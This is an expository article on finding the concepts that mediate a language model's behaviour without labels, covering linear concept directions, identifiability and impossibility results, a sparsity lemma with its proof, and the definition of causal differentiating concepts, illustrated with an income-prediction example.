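# Finding the concepts that drive a language model's behaviour without labels: sparse directions in activations

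## What is being looked for, and why data alone does not settle it

Concept discovery in language models means searching a model's internal computations for the properties of a text that determine how the model responds to it. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, typically containing a thousand or more numbers. This vector is called an activation and is written h here. The text affects the model's answer only through these vectors, so if the model's estimate of a person's income changes when a biography describes a woman, the vectors must contain some trace of her gender.

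Researchers have several ways to find such a trace when they already know which concept they want. Two recent methods are meant to work without that knowledge. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) compares texts to which a model responds differently. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of paired texts. Both assume that only a few concepts need to change between the texts they compare. They need some such assumption because activations alone are compatible with infinitely many sets of concepts.

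### Concepts that mediate behaviour

Goyal and colleagues explain their aim with an invented example. Each prompt contains a short biography and asks whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model gives "yes" a high probability for lawyers and doctors and a low one for painters and teachers. Accountants and lecturers fall in between, with a higher probability when the biography describes a man. So the probabilities fall into four ranges. Inputs in the same range form a behaviour class, a group to which the model responds in roughly the same way. Let c be the class of an input and m the number of classes, which is four here.

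Gender and occupation are the mediating concepts in this case, the latent factors through which a biography affects the answer. Let x be the text and z the vector of its d concept values. The concepts mediate the behaviour c if c is independent of x given z. Someone who knew that a biography describes a female accountant would then learn nothing more about the model's response by reading it. The concepts distinguish only what matters to the behaviour, so "accountant" and "lecturer" count as one value of occupation because the model treats them alike.

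The term "mediator" comes from causal analysis, where it means any node on the path from a cause to its effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) uses it to organise the field of causal interpretability. Its opening example is a model that refuses a request. A concept of toxicity may have mediated the refusal, or the model may have reacted to something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. If the two always occur together in the test prompts, the refusals look the same under either explanation. But a model that reacts to toxicity itself is much more likely to behave safely on new prompts.

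Telling such explanations apart requires an intervention, which means changing the mediator's value while keeping the input fixed and measuring how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from a second input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call the original input the base and the second input the source. The computation runs on the base, except that the chosen variable takes the value it would have for the source. In the salary case, suppose the base is a female accountant and the source is a male lawyer. Swapping only gender should move the model's response to the class of male accountants, while swapping only occupation should move it to the class of high earners.

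Doing this on a real network requires knowing where in h gender is stored. Mueller and colleagues point out that an interpretable feature need not correspond to a neuron, which is a single coordinate of h, and that in many known cases it occupies a subspace that no set of neurons spans. If gender and occupation share neurons, copying neuron values from the lawyer's activation into the accountant's transfers some of each. Geiger and colleagues define distributed interchange interventions, which avoid this problem by translating the activation into new coordinates, swapping values there and translating back. This works only if someone has found the right coordinates.

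### Concepts as directions

The usual guess about those coordinates is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Joshi and colleagues assume, it reads

h = Az

where A is a fixed matrix with one column for each concept. An activation is then a sum of these columns, each weighted by the value of its concept. The k-th column, a_k, is the concept direction of concept k. The idea owes much of its popularity to word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as though gender were a fixed displacement.

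If the hypothesis holds, changing a concept is a matter of addition. Let e_k be the vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Then

h + λa_k = A(z + λe_k)

so adding λ times the direction a_k raises concept k by λ and leaves every other concept alone. A steering vector is any vector that researchers add to an activation to change the model's behaviour, and by this equation the ideal one is a column of A. In practice they estimate it from examples. Arditi and colleagues obtained a direction for refusal by subtracting one mean activation from another, a case that Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, examine in detail.

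*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has a great deal of support, but it is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't linear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false, but that linear directions are good approximations of some human-interpretable features over a useful range.

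Whether a given model represents a concept linearly can also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. One experiment in the survey used a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that predicted from its activations whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Lee and colleagues conclude that any claim of linearity should name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. They also note that the theory explaining why directions should arise covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Both Goyal's and Joshi's groups take activations from the end of the network, where the theory applies but the experimental evidence is weaker.

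A circle can still satisfy the equation h = Az, because two columns of A can span the plane in which it lies, but it conflicts with the expectation that one axis carries one concept. Joshi and colleagues expect far more concepts than activation dimensions. If they are right, even someone who knew A could not recover z from h. Both methods therefore target a smaller set, either the concepts that mediate a chosen behaviour or those that vary within the paired texts. From here on, z contains only that smaller set, and different values of z give different activations.

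### How much the researcher has to know already

Methods for finding concept directions differ in what the researcher must supply. The table lists them roughly in order of how much knowledge of the concepts they require, from most to least.

| What the researcher supplies | What this reveals about the concepts | A method that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels on each text | The name and value of each concept sought | Linear probes: classifiers that read a concept from h |
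| Pairs of prompts that differ in one chosen concept | Which concept changed | Contrastive activation addition, which makes a steering vector from the differences |
| A causal model of the task | All the mediating concepts and how they combine | Distributed interchange interventions |
| Behaviour classes | Which texts the model treats alike, but not why | Causal differentiating concepts (Goyal and colleagues) |
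| Unlabelled pairs of texts | That some concepts, nobody knows which, stayed fixed | Sparse shift autoencoders (Joshi and colleagues) |
| Activations only | Nothing | Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild h from a few active features |

The order is loose in the lower half. Behaviour classes and unlabelled pairs carry different kinds of information, and neither contains the other.

For the methods discussed here, "without labels" means without concept labels. Goyal and colleagues still label every text with a behaviour class, which they obtain either from a domain expert or by clustering the probabilities that the model assigns to its responses. They do not specify concepts such as gender or occupation. They avoid concept labels partly because of the cost, and partly because supervision biases the search towards concepts people already know how to annotate, such as tense, pronoun use or the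 language of a text. If a model bases its refusals on a concept nobody has thought of, no set of concept labels will include it.

### What it means for the answer to be unique

Without labels, something else has to single out the true concepts among the alternatives. Concepts that can be singled out in this way are called identifiable. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the standard definition, which is that a statistical model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. In the paper's example of a model that is not identifiable, a program simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the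 ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish a program with μ = 1 and σ = 1 from one with μ = 2 and σ = 2.

For concept discovery the strict definition asks too much, since nothing in the data could fix the order in which a method lists its concepts or the units in which it measures them. So results come in grades. Let ẑ be the concepts that a method learns. It achieves recovery up to an affine map if

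ẑ = Lz + b

for some invertible matrix L and constant vector b. All the information in z is still there, but each learned concept may be a blend of several true ones. Recovery up to permutation and scaling is much stronger. Here L has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column, so every learned concept matches one true concept, and only order, sign and size remain open.

A small example shows how a method can get stuck at the weaker grade. Suppose there are two concepts, z₁ and z₂, independent of each other, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

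p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by an angle θ:

ẑ₁ = cos θ · z₁ + sin θ · z₂
ẑ₂ = −sin θ · z₁ + cos θ · z₂

Each new variable is Gaussian with variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables this makes them independent. The rotated pair therefore has exactly the distribution of the original pair. Let R be the rotation matrix and Rᵀ its transpose, which undoes the rotation. Then

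h = Az = (ARᵀ)(Rz)

and a researcher who proposes the directions in ARᵀ with concepts Rz explains every activation as well as one who proposes A and z. This holds for every angle, and collecting more activations changes nothing, because the rival accounts predict the same distribution down to the last detail. Statisticians have known the problem for decades from factor analysis, under the name of factor rotation.

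The angle matters a great deal for control, but not for prediction. If some weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ predicts the model's behaviour, another weighted sum of ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ predicts it equally well. But take θ = 45° and raise ẑ₁ by one unit while holding ẑ₂ fixed. Both z₁ and z₂ then go up by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Suppose z₁ is gender and z₂ is occupation, ignoring that neither is Gaussian. If the input describes a female accountant, steering along the first learned axis shifts the model's representation towards both male and a better-paid occupation. The probability of "yes" goes up, but either change alone would also have raised it, so the experimenter has learned nothing about whether gender plays a part. Someone who wanted to remove the effect of gender would also disturb the effect of occupation.

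The same holds for any L. A step of size λ along the k-th learned axis changes the true concepts by λL⁻¹e_k, which is λ times the k-th column of L⁻¹. If the concepts are recovered up to permutation and scaling, that column has a single non-zero entry and only one concept changes, but if they are recovered only up to an affine map, the column may have no zeros. High accuracy in reading concepts from the learned representation does not distinguish these cases, because a linear classifier can undo L. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat this as one case of a wider error in the field, which is to take evidence that a concept can be decoded as evidence that it can be controlled.

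### The impossibility results

For linear mixtures, the rotation problem is largely limited to Gaussian concepts. Independent component analysis, a classical technique for separating mixed signals, assumes h = Az with independent concepts that are not Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the concepts can be identified up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this intuitively. A sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than its parts, so the least Gaussian combinations of the observed numbers are the original concepts. Forré (2026) stresses in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the Gaussian exception is not an artefact of the proofs.

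This approach is hard to apply to text because it requires the concepts to be independent. Gender and occupation are correlated in real biographies, and sentiment and topic are often correlated in reviews. A method that searches for independent components will then select some mixture of the true concepts rather than the concepts themselves.

If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the hidden factors, even when they really are independent. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that with unrestricted mixing functions there are always infinitely many solutions. They published the full treatment in *Neural Networks* in 1999. Their argument rests on a construction from the early 1950s by Georges Darmois. Take two correlated variables, such as people's height and weight, and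 replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and this percentile are therefore independent components that together contain all the information in the data. But the construction would have worked equally well starting from weight, or from any smooth blend of the two, so it gives no reason to think that height is a true factor. Repeating the step extends the construction to any number of variables. On independence alone, any observed variable could pass for one of the hidden factors, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

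*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) makes this point more precise for modern representation learning. It proves that for any two or more independent factors z with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Suppose a method has found z perfectly. The same data can be explained equally well with f(z) as the factors, and relative to those factors the method's answer is completely mixed. A method that uses only the data gives the same answer in both cases, so it cannot be right in both.

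The theorem covers factors that are not Gaussian, such as uniform ones, and the rotation example can be adapted to show why. We can stretch each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. The resulting factors have the same distribution as the originals, but the rotation has mixed them.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the problem is easier in practice than in theory. They used six methods to train more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors such as shape and position. The random seed and the tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models were good, but the group found no way to identify them without access to the true factors. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered over 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached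 the same conclusion.

These impossibility results rule out only a guarantee that holds however the data were generated, for a learner that sees nothing but separate, unrelated observations. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure a method can exploit, if the method builds in the right assumption and the data satisfy it. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that even nonlinear mixtures become identifiable, up to a separate distortion of each factor, when the data form a time series with suitable structure or when another variable shifts the distribution of the factors. Behaviour classes and pairs of texts also provide information beyond the activations.

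Under the linear representation hypothesis, h = Az. If the method also searches only among linear maps, percentile constructions and stretched rotations are ruled out as rival accounts. But any invertible matrix L can still mix the concepts without changing the activations, because h = (AL⁻¹)(Lz), so accurate reconstruction alone cannot determine L. A penalty on non-zero concept values can favour one L over another. Yao and colleagues note that the only mixings that never affect such a penalty are those that reorder the concepts or flip their signs. Whether the solution with the smallest penalty is also the true one depends on how the concepts vary in the data.

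## How a sparsity assumption singles out one set of directions

Suppose two biographies are identical except that one describes a female accountant and the other a male one. Along the true concept axes, gender and occupation, their activations differ in one coordinate. On axes rotated by 45° they differ in both, because each rotated axis contains a share of gender. The rotated axes still reproduce the activations perfectly, but they need two coordinates to describe a change in one concept. If real changes tend to involve few concepts, the true axes should be the ones on which the fewest coordinates change.

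To make this precise, let z and z̃ be the concepts of two texts, and let δ = z̃ − z be the concept shift between them. If a method has recovered the concepts up to an affine map, ẑ = Lz + b, the constant b cancels in the subtraction and the learned shift is Lδ. Write ‖δ‖₀ for the number of non-zero entries in δ, and E for the average over all pairs of texts. Among the invertible matrices L, the method picks one with the smallest E‖Lδ‖₀. The true axes are among the candidates, which means that the chosen L satisfies

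E‖Lδ‖₀ ≤ E‖δ‖₀

The argument succeeds if only the true axes, up to order and scale, satisfy this inequality.

### A count with two concepts

Suppose there are two concepts. Both change between the two texts with probability p. Otherwise only one changes, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The table shows how many coordinates change in each case, both for the true axes and for a pair of axes that measure the sum z₁ + z₂ and the difference z₁ − z₂. Apart from scale and sign, the second pair is the true axes rotated by 45°.

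| What happens between the two texts | True axes | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| One concept changes | 1 | 2 |
| Both change, by amounts that vary continuously | 2 | 2 |
| Both change, each by exactly +1 or −1 | 2 | 1 |

When the amounts vary continuously, describing a pair along the true axes takes (1 − p) · 1 + p · 2 = 1 + p nonzero coordinates on average. Using the sum and difference directions always takes 2, because two continuous amounts have zero probability of cancelling exactly. The true axes therefore give a sparser description for every p below 1, and this advantage comes entirely from the pairs in which only one concept changes.

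The last row reverses the result. If both concepts change by +1, their difference stays the same, and if one rises by 1 while the other falls by 1, their sum stays the same. The average count for the rotated axes is now (1 − p) · 2 + p · 1 = 2 − p, which is less than 1 + p whenever p exceeds 1/2. At p = 0.8 the average is 1.2 for the rotated axes and 1.8 for the true axes, so a method that minimises the count would choose the wrong axes even with unlimited data.

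Binary concepts produce this kind of shift. If gender and whether an occupation is well paid each take the values 0 and 1, each can change only by +1 or −1. The limit p = 1/2 is also not safe in general. Suppose the two concepts always move in the same direction when they move together, so that every pair that differs in both consists of a badly paid woman and a well-paid man. Then, with the axes z₁ and z₁ − z₂, an average of (1 + p)/2 + (1 − p) = 1.5 − p/2 coordinates change per pair, which is fewer than with the true axes when p exceeds 1/3.

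### The lemma and its proof

In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) worked out conditions under which sparsity must single out the true axes, for any number of concepts. Their argument is part of a longer proof about prediction tasks. Joshi and colleagues state it as a separate lemma, which applies to any random vector, and use it for differences between texts.

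Let S be the set of concepts that change in a given pair, that is, the positions of the non-zero entries of δ. The lemma needs two conditions.

- Coverage: for each concept j, the changes that leave j out together include all the other concepts. Put differently, for any two concepts i and j, some pairs of texts change i without changing j.
- No cancellation: when the concepts in S change, any weighted sum of their changes is non-zero with probability 1, unless all the weights are zero. It is enough that the sizes of the changes, given S, have a joint probability density.

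If both conditions hold, L is invertible and E‖Lδ‖₀ ≤ E‖δ‖₀, then the learned concepts are the true ones up to permutation and scaling.

The proof counts the non-zero entries on each side of the inequality and compares them one by one.

1. On the true axes, coordinate j changes exactly when j is in S. So E‖δ‖₀ is the sum over all j of P(j ∈ S), where P stands for probability.

2. The k-th learned coordinate changes by L_k1 δ₁ + … + L_kd δ_d. Let N_k be the set of true concepts with a non-zero weight in this sum. If S and N_k have no concept in common, the sum is zero. If they share at least one, the sum is non-zero with probability 1, by the no-cancellation condition. So E‖Lδ‖₀ is the sum over all k of P(S ∩ N_k ≠ ∅).

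3. Each true concept j can be paired with a learned concept σ(j) that contains it, with no learned concept used twice. To see why, recall that the determinant of L is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing a single entry from every row and every column. Since L is invertible, its determinant is not zero, so at least one of these products is not zero either. All the entries in that product are non-zero, and they provide the pairing.

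4. Now subtract the two counts, matching each j with σ(j):

   E‖Lδ‖₀ − E‖δ‖₀ = Σ_j [ P(S ∩ N_σ(j) ≠ ∅) − P(j ∈ S) ]

Because N_σ(j) contains j, the learned coordinate σ(j) changes whenever j does, so no bracket can be negative. By assumption the total is not positive, so every bracket is zero.

5. A zero bracket means that the learned coordinate σ(j) changes only when j changes. So if a set S leaves j out, N_σ(j) contains nothing from S. By the coverage condition, the sets that leave j out together include every other concept, and N_σ(j) can contain none of them. Only j is left. Each learned concept therefore contains exactly one true concept, which completes the proof.

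The first four steps use only the no-cancellation condition to show that mixing can never lower the average count, and coverage then rules out ties.

The proof does not require the concepts or their changes to be independent, which is the main advantage over independent component analysis. For example, gender and occupation can be strongly correlated and usually change together, as long as each sometimes changes without the other.

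The proof also doesn't require changes to be rare, since "sparse" here means only that something stays the same. With ten concepts, the coverage condition holds even if nine of them change in every pair, as long as each concept is the one that stays fixed in some pair.

### When concepts always change together

In the two-concept example, p = 1 means that both concepts change in every pair of texts. If they change by continuous amounts, the count is 2 for the true axes and for every other choice of two axes, so the count cannot identify the true axes, however many texts a researcher collects. If a third concept sometimes changes alone and sometimes stays fixed while the other two change, the method can separate it from them but cannot separate those two from each other.

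Coverage also fails when the dependence runs in only one direction. Suppose that gender never changes unless occupation does, while occupation sometimes changes alone. By step 5, the learned concept matched with gender is then pure, because occupation does change without gender. But the learned concept matched with occupation may also contain gender, since adding gender never makes it change more often. One solution with the lowest count is

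ẑ₁ = gender
ẑ₂ = occupation + gender

An axis can now give a concept's value exactly and still change another concept when used for steering. The value of ẑ₁ gives gender exactly, but raising ẑ₁ by one unit while holding ẑ₂ fixed raises gender by one and lowers occupation by one. Raising ẑ₂ alone changes only occupation, although its value mixes the two concepts. An experimenter who checked the first axis only by reading gender from it would miss its effect on occupation.

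Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without coverage, some groups of concepts would stay entangled while the rest would separate. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) studies such partial recovery in systems that change over time. Partial recovery can still be useful, but a researcher who doesn't already know the concepts won't know which of the learned axes mix several of them.

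How often should we expect coverage to hold? Lachapelle and colleagues give an estimate for the case in which each concept enters each set S independently with probability q. After T such sets, the probability that coverage fails is at most

d(d − 1) · (1 − q(1 − q))ᵀ

With ten concepts and q = 0.2, 53 sets are enough to bring this bound below 1%. That is a reassuringly small amount of data, but the estimate assumes that concepts occur independently, and the main danger is that some depend on each other. If every text about nurses in a collection describes a woman, for instance, a larger sample from the same collection will not supply the missing combination.

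### When the sizes of change are too regular

The ±1 example satisfies coverage as long as each concept sometimes changes alone. It fails because of cancellation. Lachapelle and colleagues give a three-concept example in which the wrong axes tie with the true ones. They state it for the weights of prediction tasks, but it works equally well for concept shifts. Let the only possible shifts be (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and consider the learned concepts

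ẑ₁ = 3z₁ − z₂ + z₃
ẑ₂ = −z₁ + z₂ + 3z₃
ẑ₃ = −z₁ + 3z₂ + z₃

The first shift changes the learned concepts by (2, 0, 2), the second by (4, 2, 0) and the third by (0, 4, 4). Each shift changes two of them, the same number as on the true axes, although every learned concept mixes all three true ones.

The no-cancellation condition can fail even when the possible shifts don't form a finite list. If the shifts are Gaussian but the change in one concept determines the change in another, some weighted sum of the two changes is always zero. The lemma doesn't strictly need a joint density, however. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that shifts spread evenly over a sphere also satisfy the condition, although they have no density in the full space. For two concepts, the sphere is a circle. The four shifts (±1, ±1) also lie on a circle, but they break the condition because they come in only four directions,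 not because their length is fixed.

Binary concepts cause no problem if only one concept changes at a time. Each weighted sum to check is then a multiple of a single non-zero change, so none can cancel. This is the case p = 0 in the example, where the true axes score 1 and the rotated ones score 2. Binary values can cause problems when shifts involve several concepts at once, which is common if researchers pair texts at random.

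The lemma concerns the values a concept takes in the model, and it is not obvious whether these are binary for a concept such as gender. A person who labels biographies may use two values, while the model represents gender more or less strongly depending on the names and pronouns in the text. Graded values would prevent exact cancellation, but they would also create small differences between texts that a labeller regards as equal in gender, and a strict count treats a tiny difference the same as a large one.

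Practical methods also replace the count with something easier to optimise, usually the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries. Lachapelle and colleagues make a substitution of this kind and warn that the sum depends on scale. A method could make the sum arbitrarily small by shrinking the penalised numbers and enlarging others to compensate. To prevent this, they normalise the learned representation.

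Even with the scale fixed, the lemma does not carry over to the sum of sizes. Suppose the changes in the two concepts are independent and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. At p = 0.9, the average sum is 0.95 on the true axes and about 0.92 on axes rotated by 45° without stretching, so minimising the sum selects the rotated axes even though the amounts are continuous. With Gaussian changes of equal variance, the true axes give the lower average sum for every p below 1. The sum is therefore safest as a substitute for the count when many pairs change few concepts, whereas the count itself requires only coverage and the absence of cancellation.

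### What researchers take to be sparse

Quantities other than the concept shift between two texts may also be sparse. Researchers in causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover causal variables from raw data such as images, have assumed sparsity in several different quantities, and each assumption requires different data.

Some results assume that the map from concepts to observations is sparse. Goyal and colleagues cite Moran, Sridhar, Wang and Blei (2022), who recover hidden factors through a nonlinear map when each observed component depends on only some of the factors. Zheng and colleagues made a related assumption the same year, called structural sparsity. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* explains that this assumption restricts which sources influence which observed variables, without requiring the map to have a particular algebraic form. For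 a language model, the corresponding assumption would be that the matrix A in h = Az has many zeros, so that each neuron depends on few concepts. This assumption fits poorly with the evidence that many interpretable features are spread across neurons.

A single observation may also contain only a few concepts. In *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) study data in which each measurement carries information about only some of the causal variables, and which ones varies between measurements. They prove one result for linear maps, without assuming a particular form for the causal model, and another for piecewise linear maps with Gaussian variables. Neither result requires paired observations. According to Joshi and colleagues, the proof by Xu, Yao and colleagues reuses the argument from the lemma, with sparsity in the variables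 themselves rather than in their changes.

This assumption suits concepts that are absent from most texts, such as chess. It suits gender and occupation less well, since every biography in the salary example has a value for both and neither has a natural zero. Sparse autoencoders also assume that few features are active in each text, but they typically learn more features than the activation has dimensions, so they need different conditions from the lemma's.

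Comparing two observations removes the need for a natural zero, because whatever they share cancels. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) considered pairs of images that share some factors, such as two frames from a video of a robot arm in which only some joints have moved. They proved that knowing how many factors changed, but not which ones, is enough to recover each factor up to a separate distortion. The theorem allows a smooth, invertible nonlinear map but requires the factors to be continuous and independent.

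It also requires that, for each factor, two pairs can occur that both leave that factor fixed and together change all the others. This is the coverage condition with just two sets. Since the theorem fixes the number of factors that change, each pair must change at least about half of them, for example at least five out of ten. So this guarantee, too, allows fairly dense changes, and in fact depends on them.

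In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues did not give their method the number of factors that changed between the images in a pair. For each pair, the method measured how much each learned coordinate differed between the two images, and it treated a coordinate as shared if its difference fell below the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences. They trained over 15,000 models on five image data sets and found that they could learn separate factors reliably without using the true factors to select the good models. In Locatello's earlier experiments on unpaired images, there had been no way to do this. The group concedes that real data may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

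*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) drops the requirement that the hidden factors be independent. In its main example, an agent moves balls around a scene, and the hidden factors are the balls' coordinates. The learner sees the scene before and after each move but isn't told what moved or how far. It trains an encoder and guesses a fixed shift for each kind of move, so that the encoded scene after the move equals the encoded scene before it plus the shift.

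Their results show that the encoder can recover the coordinates up to an affine map without any sparsity assumption, even though the images depend on the coordinates nonlinearly. This requires that the same moves apply to every scene and together span all the dimensions, along with some smoothness conditions. If in addition each move changes a single coordinate and the learner guesses only shifts of that kind, the encoder recovers the coordinates up to permutation and scaling. This is because multiplying by L must then turn every single-concept shift into a single-coordinate shift, so each column of L has just one non-zero entry.

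When each move changes both coordinates of a ball, and the learner knows which moves affect the same ball, Ahuja and colleagues' method can separate the balls from one another but not the two coordinates of each ball. The method can isolate a factor that two moves share, such as factor 2 when one move changes factors 1 and 2 and another changes factors 2 and 3.

Related work uses sparsity in how a system develops over time. Lachapelle's earlier *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) connects recovering hidden factors with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, the idea that a change in the world usually alters only a few causal mechanisms. The learner also observes actions or time, and it looks for a representation in which each action affects few factors and each factor depends on few earlier ones. Ahuja and colleagues note that this result, unlike their own, assumes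 a particular family of distributions for the factors.

In the work that produced the lemma, Lachapelle and colleagues assumed that many prediction tasks share one set of hidden factors z, and that each task depends on only a few of them. If a task depends on Wz, where W is a matrix of weights, a learner with the mixed factors Lz can make the same predictions using the weights WL⁻¹, but WL⁻¹ generally has more nonzero entries than W. The proof is the one given above, with task weights in place of concept shifts.

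They tested the idea on 3D Shapes, a set of rendered images with known factors. They generated tasks whose labels were sparse weighted sums of those factors plus noise. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the method recovered the factors well even when they were strongly correlated. Independent component analysis, applied to a representation learned without the penalty, did much worse as the correlation grew. They did not resolve how to choose the penalty's strength when the factors are unknown, because a mixed representation can fit held-out data just as well as the true one.

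A language model's behaviour can serve as the outcome in this scheme. Goyal and colleagues cite Lachapelle's work as their motivation, but they make a stricter assumption that changing one concept is enough to move some inputs from one behaviour class to another. They adapt their proof from Ahuja and colleagues' proof for shifts in a single factor.

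## Concepts that separate one behaviour from another

Goyal and colleagues start with single texts, each labelled only with the model's behaviour. Two texts from different behaviour classes usually differ in many ways at once. The biographies of a lawyer and a painter, for example, may differ in gender and much else besides occupation. Goyal and colleagues therefore assume that at least one pair of texts, one from each class, differs much more simply. They derive this assumption from a definition of what it means for one concept to separate two behaviours.

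### Behaviour classes and the high-level model

When researchers form behaviour classes by clustering the model's output probabilities, they borrow a technique called causal feature learning. Chalupka and colleagues developed it to find high-level causes in raw measurements, such as El Niño in data on wind speeds and sea surface temperatures. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, describe its rule for grouping causes. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ belong together if

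P(y | do(x₁)) = P(y | do(x₂)) for every outcome y

where do(x) means that someone sets the input to x instead of merely observing it. In climate data the difference matters, because a hidden common cause can make two measurements move together. With a language model it disappears, since a researcher can enter any text and read off the probabilities.

Goyal and colleagues assume that a high-level model M assigns a behaviour class c = M(z) to each combination z of concept values. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) also uses a high-level model, but the researchers know that model in full, so they can predict what any swap of values should do and check whether the network does the same. Goyal and colleagues know neither the rule nor the concepts in it, and instead make two assumptions about M. The first is that the logarithm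 of each class's probability is a weighted sum of the concept values, plus a term that is the same for every class. The second is that every concept can, on its own, separate some pair of classes.

### The definition, applied to the income example

In the salary example, M has two inputs, gender and occupation level. The four classes are high earners, medium-earning men, medium-earning women and low earners.

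Goyal and colleagues define separation using interchange interventions on M, so the definition concerns the concepts and not the network's activations. Let z be the concept vector of a text in class k and z̃ that of a text in class l. Let z[r ← z̃_r] be z with its r-th entry replaced by that of z̃. Concept r is the causal differentiating concept between k and l if it meets two conditions.

- Necessary: for every z in class k, every z̃ in class l and every other concept s, M(z[s ← z̃_s]) ≠ l. Swapping any other single concept never produces the new behaviour.
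- Sufficient: for at least one z in class k and one z̃ in class l, M(z[r ← z̃_r]) = l. Swapping concept r sometimes produces it.

Goyal and colleagues name occupation as the concept that must change between high and low earners. The rest of this table follows from applying their definition to the other pairs.

| Classes | Separating concept | Who moves from the first class to the second | Who moves from the second class to the first |
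|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | Occupation | Everyone | Everyone |
| High, medium men | Occupation | Men only | Everyone |
| High, medium women | Occupation | Women only | Everyone |
| Low, medium men | Occupation | Men only | Everyone |
| Low, medium women | Occupation | Women only | Everyone |
| Medium men, medium women | Gender | Everyone | Everyone |

The necessary condition holds in all six rows. Changing gender does not change the class of high or low earners, and it moves medium earners only between the two medium classes, so it never produces the changes attributed to occupation in the table. In the last row, swapping occupation has no effect because both texts have the same occupation level.

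The middle rows show why the sufficient condition requires only one successful swap. If a female lawyer is given a male accountant's occupation, she joins the medium-earning women, and she would also have to change gender to join the men. If the definition required the swap to work for every text, occupation would fail in four of the six rows.

The word "necessary" is stronger than the condition behind it, which rules out other single concepts but not combinations of them. Goyal and colleagues also overstate the condition in their abstract, where they describe the concepts as ones that "must be changed to elicit a different model behavior". For example, a moderation model might remove a message if it contains a threat, or if it contains both an insult and a slur, and issue a warning for an insult or a slur alone. Threat is then the causal differentiating concept between messages the model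 leaves alone and messages it removes, because it is the only concept that can get a harmless message removed by itself. But adding both an insult and a slur would also get the message removed, so adding a threat isn't necessary.

### Rules under which a concept fails to qualify

The main assumption is that every concept in z is the causal differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes. In the income example, gender satisfies this assumption even though it separates only one of the six pairs.

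The assumption fails for some simple rules. Suppose the model says "yes" if a person is male and has a well-paid job, and "no" otherwise. Changing gender moves a female lawyer into the "yes" class, and changing occupation does the same for a male painter. Each concept therefore meets the sufficient condition but makes the other fail the necessary condition, so neither qualifies, although both mediate the behaviour. The assumption fails in the same way for an "either but not both" rule, because changing either concept always reverses the outcome.

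These are instances of a general limit on problems with two classes, which Goyal and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose that concept r qualifies, and that changing only some other concept s can move a text from one class to the other. One version of the text is then in class k and the other in class l, so changing s alone in the version in k produces l, which the necessary condition forbids. No concept other than r can therefore change the class by itself. If every combination of concept values can occur, at most one concept can qualify when there are two classes, and only if the behaviour depends on nothing else. This limit applies when a researcher sorts responses simply into refusals and answers.

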